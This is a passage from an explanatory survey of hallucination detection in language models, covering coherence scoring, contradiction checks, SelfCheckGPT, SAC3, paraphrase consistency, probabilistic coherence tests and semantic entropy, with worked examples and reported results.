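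The formula gives odd results even as a measure of flow. A text that repeats one sentence ten times gets a perfect score of 1. Reversing the order of a story's sentences doesn't change its score, because the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. Putra and Tokunaga linked each sentence to the most similar sentences elsewhere in the text as well as to its neighbors. This helps with passages that return to an earlier topic, but the links still measure only similarity.

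### Trained scorers and prompted judges

A scorer can be trained to recognize incoherence from examples. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) built one for conversations in *DEAM*, using real conversations between people as coherent examples and damaged copies as incoherent ones. Earlier researchers had made such copies by shuffling the turns or inserting lines from other conversations, but advanced chatbots rarely drift completely off topic. Ghazarian and colleagues instead converted each conversation into a graph of its meaning, altered the graph, and had a language model turn it back into fluent text.

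DEAM alters the graphs in four ways. It inserts a negated version of something a speaker stated, swaps pronouns and names, replaces words with others from the same conversation, or removes questions and details so that a speaker seems to lose interest. A RoBERTa classifier then learns to distinguish the originals from the altered copies, and the DEAM score is the probability it assigns to "coherent".

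DEAM's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with people's coherence ratings on a set of 125 conversations (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement). The same classifier reached only 0.29 to 0.32 when trained on the older kinds of damage. DEAM's correlation was only 0.19 on a second set of 2,200 conversations. Leaving contradictions out of the training lowered the correlation on the first set to 0.39, and leaving out the loss of interest lowered it to 0.34. A low DEAM score can therefore reflect a contradiction, a wrong pronoun, an irrelevant word or a bored speaker, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

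DEAM's training did not penalize statements for being false. Some of its coherent examples came from TopicalChat, in which crowdworkers discuss reading material supplied by the researchers. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists check a sample of TopicalChat replies and found that 64% contained something the material did not support. DEAM was therefore trained to rate such conversations as coherent. That is reasonable for a measure of flow, but it makes DEAM a poor candidate for detecting invented facts.

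Prompting a language model to act as a judge is now a common alternative. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used one to check whether models still wrote sensibly after changes to their internal activations. They first told the judge to ignore correctness, but also reserved the top score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations. They replaced that prompt with one that states, "An answer can contain false or fabricated claims and still be coherent." The new prompt still lets the judge lower the score for internal contradictions.

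With this prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the full 100 points to 872 of 960 answers, all from models with only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody compared these scores with human ratings. If the scores are roughly right, even small models now write so smoothly that a coherence score barely distinguishes their answers. A judge that follows the prompt would also give full marks to a well-written paragraph that pairs sotorasib with the wrong mutation.

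### Do false replies read better than true ones?

Sui and colleagues see confabulation as a form of storytelling and claim that hallucinated text is on average *more* coherent than truthful text. They measure narrativity, or how story-like a text is, as the probability that a classifier they trained on labeled Reddit posts assigns to "story".

The table gives the mean narrativity in their three collections of dialogue. The last column gives the estimated AUROC of narrativity as a risk score for hallucination, calculated from the means and standard deviations, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

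| Collection | Writers of the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |

On HaluEval, the small difference reverses among the most story-like replies. The 75th percentile score is 0.768 for truthful replies and 0.759 for hallucinated ones.

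People wrote the replies in FaithDial, so a storytelling impulse in language models probably doesn't explain the larger gap there. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues explain in *FaithDial* (2022) that one person asked questions and another answered with the help of a sentence from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers later labeled the answers and rewrote the unfaithful ones. In one conversation, the questioner is afraid of sharks and asks whether the other person surfs. The reply begins "I absolutely love to surf", which counts as hallucination because the Wikipedia sentence on surfing doesn't support it, though the writer may well surf.

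Such replies are common. Dziri and colleagues examined hallucinations in the collection from which FaithDial takes its conversations, and 51% were disclosures of personal opinions, feelings or experiences, which their definition counts as hallucinations even if true. A classifier trained on Reddit stories will presumably rate "I love to surf" as more story-like than a definition of surfing. Sui and colleagues also counted generic replies such as "Sounds good" as truthful, and these contain no story. The gap on FaithDial may therefore arise mostly because talking about oneself resembles telling a story.

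BEGIN has the same problem, because two of the three models that contributed to it had learned to imitate the personal disclosures in their training data. HaluEval partly avoids it, but its false replies came from ChatGPT after it was told to give false answers, which is not how a model confabulates in ordinary use.

The evidence for coherence itself is even weaker. Sui and colleagues scored 65,287 texts with DEAM and regressed coherence on narrativity. The relation was positive but very weak (pseudo *R*² = 0.004). The fitted coefficients imply that raising narrativity from 0.518 to 0.620, the whole gap on FaithDial, raises expected coherence from about 0.652 to 0.660.

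According to the abstract, hallucinated outputs are more coherent than truthful ones, but neither this regression nor any other reported result compares the coherence of the two groups directly. The claim rests on two correlations: hallucinated replies are more story-like, and story-like replies are more coherent. Both correlations are weak, so they could hold even if hallucinated replies were less coherent than truthful ones on average.

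Dziri and colleagues have more direct evidence that faithfulness and flow can conflict. They compared models trained on the Wikipedia conversations, including CTRL, which its developers had designed to stay close to the source. CTRL hallucinated in 36% of its replies, against 81% for GPT-2. But another 42% of CTRL's replies were faithful to the source and didn't fit the conversation, often because the model had copied the Wikipedia text, against 4% for GPT-2. A user who chose between these models by coherence alone could easily pick GPT-2, even though it hallucinated more.

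### False answers in the right vocabulary

The similarity formula has another weakness, which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) traces to the contrastive training of sentence encoders. This training uses pairs of related texts and moves their embeddings closer together, while moving those of unrelated texts apart. Texts count as related based on their words, topics and phrasing, not on whether they are true.

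Marín uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, appear in similar contexts and fit the question equally well, so their embeddings are close together. KRAS G12C and G12D should be at least as hard to separate. Marín calls answering "Sydney" a factual error within the frame of a correct answer, and reserves "confabulation" for answers whose content falls outside the region of the embedding space where plausible answers lie. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model would repeat the answer.

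To test the idea, Marín used TruthfulQA, which pairs 817 questions with a true answer and a popular misconception. If false answers were less similar to the question, similarity would give an AUROC above 0.5. It gave 0.365, so the misconceptions were usually closer to the question than the true answers were. An NLI model did worse, at 0.311. Marín attributes this to style, since the misconceptions are short and confident while the true answers are longer and more hedged. Reversing the NLI score would raise its AUROC to 0.689, but only by rewarding cautious wording, which a model can easily use in a wrong answer.

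Other false answers tend to be less similar to the question than correct answers are. Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was more similar to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, where guessing would give 50%. On HaluEval, whose false answers were written to order, the same comparison succeeded in 88% to 97% of pairs. A detector can therefore look much better on such a benchmark than it would on sincere attempts to answer.

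The success rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake. When asked what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL, the non-expert described splitting a query among parallel workers instead of combining rows that share a value. This explanation had the same form and much of the same vocabulary as a correct one. In subjects where answers follow such a template, the success rate was 57%, close to guessing. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in terms from a neighboring field. In subjects with this type of mistake, the rate was 88%. One person wrote all of the false answers, so the exact percentages may reflect that person's habits, but the difference fits what one would expect from the training process.

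### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Coherence may be more useful for describing confabulations than for detecting them. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 ICML paper, adapts a distinction that Kopelman drew in 1987 from patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations were confident, elaborate and internally coherent, while provoked ones were briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

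The paper turns these features into three measurements. It uses low entropy in the model's token probabilities as a sign of confident delivery, an elaboration ratio to measure how much story surrounds the answer, and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence as a sign of failed self-monitoring. A program uses these measurements to sort each response into one of six categories. On 50 responses that people had also labeled, the program's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

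The test covered 200 responses to trivia questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, and 66% of its responses were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the time. Accuracy was 3% with reasoning off and 17% with it on, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show the improvement but not the rise in confabulations.

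The clinical labels do not fit well here, however. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* gives the usual medical criterion: provoked confabulations answer a direct question, and spontaneous ones arise without any external stimulus. By this criterion, every confabulated answer to a trivia question is provoked. The program instead separates elaborate, confident errors from brief or hesitant ones. This distinction is still useful because elaborate errors are more likely to convince a reader. But Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as arbitrary, and to check whether either kind of error is arbitrary, one would have to ask the model the same question several times.

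### Finding contradictions inside one text

Contradictions are much better evidence of error than poor flow. If an answer dates the opening of the Alder Bridge to 1931 and later to 1934, a reader can tell without checking another source that at least one of those dates is wrong.

A typical detector splits the text into claims and gives every pair of claims to an NLI model. It then reports the pairs whose probability of contradiction exceeds a threshold. Each of *n* claims can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

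*n*(*n* − 1)/2

A text with ten claims has 45 pairs to check for contradiction. A short biography with 41 claims has 820, and a long report with 1,000 has 499,500. An NLI model's output depends on the order of the two claims, so a careful check runs each pair in both orders.

False alarms are often a bigger problem than computing time. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of consistent sentence pairs, it will raise about eight false alarms on a consistent biography with 820 pairs. Many of these come from missing context. "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is open" are compatible if the first refers to 1952 and the second to today. An article can also quote two engineers who disagree without contradicting itself.

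Developers can reduce the number of pairs by comparing each claim only with those nearby. In a text of 200 claims, comparing each with the next ten cuts the pairs from 19,900 to 1,945. But this method misses a date on the first page that conflicts with one on the last, and human readers are also most likely to overlook distant contradictions. Comparing only claims about the same person or thing keeps the distant pairs, as long as the program recognizes that "the bridge", "it" and "Marlowe's Bridge" refer to the same thing.

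Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. For example, a text might say that a bridge was begun in the autumn of 1930, took two years to build and was finished in 1931. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Checking every group of three in a text of 200 claims would take about 1.3 million comparisons. A language model can in principle find such conflicts by reading the whole text once, although it may overlook them in a long document.

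In an early study, Mündler and colleagues (2023) had the model write a second sentence to fill the place of each sentence in a generated text, then asked a language model whether the two contradicted each other. They found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, and their detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%. Only one sentence of each pair appears in the text a user would read, so 17.7% is not the rate at which ChatGPT's texts contradicted themselves. The method is closer to comparing repeated answers.

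Later tests looked for contradictions within a text. For *ContraDoc* (2023), Li, Raheja and Kumar assembled long documents containing self-contradictions. GPT-4 did best of the four models they tried and could outperform people, but it was unreliable on contradictions that depended on nuance and context. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov inserted plot holes into human-written stories. Leading models of the time had trouble finding them, even with more reasoning, and did worse on longer stories. Current models are probably better at both tasks, but the effect of length is a reason to test a detector on texts as long as those it will check.

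Even a perfect contradiction detector could not show which of two contradictory claims is false, and both may be. If a text says that a bridge opened in 1931 and later says 1934, but it opened in 1932, deleting either date makes the text consistent but still wrong. Finding no contradictions proves less, because it shows only that all the claims could be true together, which is also the case for the claims in a carefully plotted novel.

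The check also gets weaker as answers get shorter, because there are fewer pairs of claims to compare. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" makes only one claim, so a program has nothing to compare it with until someone asks the model again. Training a model to avoid contradictions might just lead it to make fewer claims.

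## Comparing repeated answers and answers to related questions

A program can ask a model the same question again and compare the new answers with the first. The comparison requires only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a score for each sentence of a longer answer:

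1. The model writes a main answer at temperature 0.
2. The model answers the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used 20 of these samples.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each whole sample.
4. The program averages the results over the samples, which gives the sentence a score between 0 (the samples agree with it) and 1 (they contradict it).

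They tried several ways to do the comparison. In one, an NLI model takes the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. The program keeps the raw scores for entailment (*z*ₑ) and contradiction (*z*_c) and drops the one for neutral:

contradiction = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*_c))

sentence score = (1/*N*) Σₙ contradiction with sample *n*

The prompt version replaces the NLI model with a language model, which is prompted to answer yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1, and any other reply as 0.5.

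Take the sentence "Edith Marlowe designed the Alder Bridge" and five samples, with invented raw scores.

| Sample | *z*ₑ | *z*_c | NLI version | Prompt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Marlowe | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Names Thomas Reeve | −1 | 4 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Names Marlowe | 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Names Henry Cole | −1 | 4 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Gives the date but no designer | −1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.55 | 0.60 |

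If all five samples date the opening to 1931, the sentence with the date scores about 0.02, so a reader can see which part of the answer to doubt.

The fifth sample doesn't mention the designer, so neutral is the correct label, and the full classifier gives it about 98% if its raw score is 4. With neutral removed, the result depends on a small difference between two labels that the full classifier gives very low probabilities. Swapping their raw scores would change 0.73 to 0.27 and the average to 0.46. The prompt version counts a sample that doesn't mention a detail as not supporting it. In both versions, a true but obscure detail can look invented because the other samples don't mention it.

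Using four times as many samples also halves the typical error in the prompt version's score. If 60% of a model's answers fail to support a sentence, the score will typically differ from 0.6 by about 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty.

### Biographies and competition mathematics

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and labeled each of the 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% were partly wrong, and 40% had nothing to do with the real subject.

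They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random detector's AUC-PR, unlike its AUROC, depends on how common the target is, so here it scores 73 out of 100 at finding false sentences and 27 at finding true ones.

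| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 27.0 | none |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word of the sentence in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI version | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompt version | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Comparing samples worked better than using GPT-3's own probabilities, even with the crude method in the third row, which only checks whether each word of a sentence appears in the samples. Using four samples instead of twenty lowered the prompt version's correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

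These results come from a model that invented most of what it wrote. Manakul and colleagues also tested the harder task of finding the completely wrong sentences in passages that were not invented from start to finish. Random ranking scores 30 on this task, while the NLI version scored 45 and the prompt version 53. Current models make fewer mistakes and surround them with true statements, so the harder task is probably the better guide to how the method would do now. When the prompt version compared sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, its score rose from 53 to 65 on the harder task but stayed at about 93 on the easier one.

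In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of check to mathematics. GPT-4o answered each of 998 problems five times. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The researchers picked one solution per problem to judge and used the others as samples. Of the solutions they picked, 861 contained an error and 137 were correct.

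With GPT-4o as the checker, the AUC-PR for finding accurate text fell from 74 on the biographies to 24 on the mathematics. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that these methods detect wrong solutions well but cannot confirm right ones. Base rates explain part of this pattern. Because 86% of the solutions were wrong, random ranking would score 86 at finding wrong ones, only 8 points below GPT-4o's 94, and 14 at finding correct ones.

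Even so, GPT-4o did little better than chance at recognizing correct solutions. One difficulty is that two solutions can share nearly every step but differ in the final number, or reach the same number by different routes. GPT-3.5 scored much higher with the same yes-or-no question, at 57. The samples therefore contained useful evidence that GPT-4o failed to use, so the collapse was due at least partly to the checker.

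Methods that compare short answers, such as semantic entropy, can avoid some of these problems.

### Changing the question instead of the seed

In 2023, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer every time someone asked "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) cite this consistent error as a reason to vary the question's wording as well as the random seed. ChatGPT also repeatedly answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?", claiming once that 7 and 13 divide it and once that 7 and 19 do. It correctly answered yes to the reworded question "Is the number 3691 prime?"

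SAC3 uses such differences to detect errors. It prompts a language model to write ten paraphrases of the original question, then has the model compare each with the original and discards any whose meaning has changed. The model being tested answers each remaining question once. SAC3 then compares question-and-answer pairs, because different answers can mean the same thing. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than itself and one?"

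The question score is the share of the new pairs that disagree in meaning with the original pair. A second model also answers the original question and the paraphrases, which gives two more scores of the same kind. The total is

total = question score + λ (second model's score on the original + its score on the paraphrases)

where λ sets how much weight the second model gets. Suppose that the first model answers "not prime" ten times out of ten to the original wording but "prime" to nine of the ten paraphrases. Resampling gives 0 and the question score is 0.9. If the second model answers "prime" to the original and to eight paraphrases, its scores are 1 and 0.8, and with λ = 1 the total is 2.7 out of a possible 3.

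The table shows the AUROC on four sets of questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model being tested and Guanaco-33B, a smaller open model, as the second model.

| Questions | Resampling | Paraphrases | Second model | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 | not reported | not reported |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 | not reported | not reported |
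| HotpotQA (requires combining facts) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| NQ-open (general knowledge) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are poor evidence. Every number in the prime set is prime, and no senator in the other set exists. Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves, and these were always "no" for the primes and always "yes" for the senators. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question about primes would therefore get a perfect AUROC even if it couldn't recognize a prime. In one senator example, the model replied to the paraphrases that it knew of no such person, which counted as disagreement with the false "yes". On the other two sets, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people labeled them. The gain of about 0.07 from paraphrasing on those sets is more believable, and it is still useful because most of it came from the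 first five paraphrases.

Whether a second model helps depends on which facts it has learned. Guanaco raised the score on HotpotQA more than paraphrasing did, but added nothing on NQ-open. When Zhang and colleagues tested only false answers about senators, paraphrasing detected 97% of them. Guanaco detected 46% and the smaller Falcon-7B detected 21%, because both models often declined to answer.

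### Starting the answer with an expression of doubt

Checking each answer with ten paraphrases or twenty samples takes a lot of computation. Joo, Min and colleagues needed only one extra answer in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025). They asked the model the same question again, but began its answer with "I am not sure but it could be" and let it finish the sentence. When asked when the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case was born, GPT-3 first answered 1839, then 1845 with the new opening. The correct year was 1813.

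A natural language inference (NLI) model compares the answers given before and after the expression of doubt, and the risk score is the model's raw score for contradiction minus its raw score for entailment. For about 1,000 questions each from NQ-open and HotpotQA, people also judged whether the two answers agreed. On NQ-open, 90% of right answers stayed the same after the expression of doubt, but only 43% of wrong ones did. On HotpotQA, the figures were 88% and 45%.

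A simple rule on NQ-open would be to flag every answer that changes. It would catch 57% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 10% of the right ones. Since GPT-3 answered 54% of the questions correctly, about five out of six flagged answers would be wrong. The rule would miss the other 43% of wrong answers, and Joo and colleagues found that the change in GPT-3's token probabilities was hardly better than chance at separating these from right answers.

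In a larger test, the method reached an AUROC of 0.741 on NQ-open, against 0.681 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT with eight samples. On HotpotQA, the two scored about the same, at 0.727 and 0.730. The doubt expressed in the method's openings probably contributes little, because the confident opening "It must be" worked about as well, with 0.723 on NQ-open and 0.746 on HotpotQA. Any opening that disrupts the model's usual way of answering may be enough. GPT-3 sometimes completed confident openings oddly, as in "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information."

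With only two answers to compare, one mistake by the NLI model decides the outcome. GPT-3 first named Rachel, Nevada, as the place 25 miles south of Groom Lake, which matched the answer key, and then switched to Las Vegas. The NLI model scored these answers as agreeing, so the final verdict, that the first answer was right, was correct only by accident.

GPT-3 was already an old model when this study appeared, and it completed text rather than holding a conversation. The method may need changes to work with current chatbots, because many reason at length before answering and some do not let a user write the start of the chatbot's reply.

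### How many wrong answers a new wording corrects

Kim and colleagues measured how often rewording a question turns a wrong answer into a right one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question with several instructions and five sampling settings. The table sorts the questions that the models first answered wrongly, based on ten paraphrases of each. For the last column, one of the instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

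| Result across all variants | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, never expressed doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

Most of the wrong answers were therefore not fixed. The paraphrases could have contained hints, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases made the correct answer more probable. On average they hardly did, and the effect differed little between questions the model answered correctly under at least one paraphrase and questions it answered correctly under none.

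Even among the rescued questions, the right answer appeared in a median of only 17% of the rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Taking the most common answer would usually keep a wrong one, so rewording is better for detecting these errors than for correcting them. If each rewording independently has a 17% chance of producing the right answer, the chance of getting it at least once is 53% with four rewordings and 84% with ten. The chance of seeing some disagreement is at least as high, because a different wrong answer also counts.

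The 36% in the second row includes questions to which a model gave a different wrong answer each time, so it is not the share of self-consistent errors.

Allowing the model to answer "I don't know" greatly changed the second row, and adding the instruction takes almost no effort. But a question moves to the third row if the model expresses doubt on even one variant of it. The change does not mean that the model would usually admit ignorance, or that it would stay confident on questions it can answer.

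The errors left in the second row were hard to detect. Seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT, missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 36% of the errors that some rewording corrected. The detectors differed widely from one another, and both models are small, so these percentages may not hold for leading models.

### Answers tied together by probability

A program can prompt a model for the same fact again by paraphrasing the question, or for different facts that must be consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates a 30% chance that a bridge will close next winter, it should estimate a 70% chance that the bridge will stay open.

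The law of total probability gives a more demanding check. Suppose that a model gives a 40% chance of a wet winter, a 50% chance that the bridge closes if the winter is wet, and a 10% chance if it is dry. The overall chance that it closes must then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. In general, if exactly one of the conditions *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on holds, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*z*₁) *P*(*X* given *z*₁) + *P*(*z*₂) *P*(*X* given *z*₂) + …

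If the model answers 0.45 when someone asks directly whether the bridge will close, its answers cannot all be right.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven leading models in this way. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, given reports from several news sources. Some sources are careful and some careless, and the model must infer which kind each one is. The correct probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

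The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the one the model's other answers imply. Potash measured it in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. For the bridge, the probabilities 0.45 and 0.26 become log-odds of −0.20 and −1.05, so the residual is 0.85.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Mean error against the truth |
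|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Mean incoherence varied about 4.5-fold. For the two most coherent models, the gap averaged less than two percentage points.

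The third column separates inconsistent judgments from unstable ones. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Averaging several answers will reduce a residual that scatters around zero as the wording changes, but not one that stays on the same side of zero. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's is mostly scatter, while much of Gemini's persists across wordings. The persistent residual gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the mean, as it does for DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most items and far off on a few. These estimates rest on only 83 cases, and the uncertainty is wide; for Opus, the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.14.

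Within every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. For example, two estimates that are 0.85 apart cannot both be within 0.4 of the truth.

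The residual does not show which estimate is wrong. When the two estimates clashed, the one built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku. DeepSeek gave a wrong direct answer when asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. It answered 67%, which was the rate among the batteries that the technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Most of those came from the production line that did better under slow charging. DeepSeek's answers about each production line were correct and implied the true figure of 60.5%.

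A small residual is weaker evidence, since GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were almost always consistent with each other but still off by an average of 0.34. Some of that error may come from the items, because many describe probabilities in words such as "usually", while the correct answer depends on numbers the models never saw.

Easier checks found little incoherence. When Potash added up a model's probabilities for all the possible conditions, the typical total was within 0.02 of 1 for every model. Residuals were also close to zero when an item stated every number and required only one short calculation. They were largest, up to 0.80 for Haiku, when a model had to interpret verbal descriptions and combine several linked claims. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

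The check requires at least five questions for each answer, and someone has to find a suitable set of conditions. Finding these conditions is natural for a forecast or a diagnosis, but much less so for a question like which protein a drug targets.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compare a statement with many others that the model accepts or leaves open. In their example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but the claim about Oslo is more fragile because the model also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Their stability score is the share of these other statements that, when assumed true, leave the model's probability for the original claim above a threshold. They estimate the probabilities from the model's internal activations, so the method does not work through an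 ordinary chat window.

The study tested 12 models on city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions. A statement's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so the stability score adds information beyond probability. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, among statements with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them. This makes stability a reasonable predictor of which answers a model will abandon when challenged. It is a less direct guide to which answers are false, because a false statement that fits well with a model's other mistakes can be very stable.

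## Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A program samples several answers, groups those that share a meaning, and computes the entropy across the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it and tested it more widely in 2024.

### Why entropy over wordings misleads

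Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers makes a model look less certain than it is. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues about the capital of France, these two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and "London" has 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if "Rome" replaced "It's Paris". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33. The entropy with "Rome" stays at 0.94 because all three answers have different meanings.

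The problem gets worse as answers get longer. A sentence about sotorasib can start with the drug or the protein, name the mutation in full or in short, and mention lung cancer or not. Ten sampled sentences will therefore often be ten different strings, even if the model has learned the fact. Their entropy over strings is then ln 10, or 2.303, whether all ten name G12C or each names a different mutation.

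### Sorting answers by meaning

The program first draws the answers from a single model, changing only the random seed. It then sorts them into semantic clusters, groups of answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets KRAS", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't specify the mutation, so the two go in separate clusters.

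The entailment test has to include the question. "G12C" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "Which KRAS mutation does sotorasib target?" it means that sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before giving the pair to an NLI model. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 instead, giving it the question and both answers and asking for one of the three NLI labels.

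The clustering goes through the answers one at a time:

1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If both directions come out as entailment, the answer joins that cluster. If no cluster matches, it starts a new one.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has placed every answer.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer only with the first member of each cluster avoids many of these comparisons. If all ten share a meaning, nine comparisons are enough.

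To check the clustering, Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 cases by hand from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and another 300 from CoQA, a set of questions about passages. The NLI model matched their labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases and 95.3% of the CoQA cases. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and agreement on a sample of 100 fell to 61%. The score predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, which gave varied answers that still made sense. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method very sensitive to details such as temperature.

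Some clustering mistakes come from the classifier, which has the weaknesses already described for faithfulness checks. Others come from deciding how small a difference in meaning should count. In a blog post, Farquhar and colleagues mention that the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The two might be close enough in other contexts, but only "brain" is correct here. The program also makes the opposite mistake, such as separating a year from an exact date in that year.

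### From clusters to a score

The probability-weighted version of the score uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers. If *p*(*s*) is the weight of answer *s*, the probability of cluster *C*ᵢ is

*P*(*C*ᵢ) = (sum of *p*(*s*) over the answers in *C*ᵢ) / (sum of *p*(*s*) over all the sampled answers)

and the score is

semantic entropy = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ)

Dividing by the total makes the cluster probabilities add up to one. They otherwise would not, partly because ten samples rarely include every answer the model might give, and partly because of how the weights account for answer length.

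The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12. A cluster of short answers would then outweigh a cluster of long ones just because its members are short. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them:

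*p*(*s*) = exp((1/*N*) Σⱼ ln *p*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. Both answers in the example now get a weight of 0.9.

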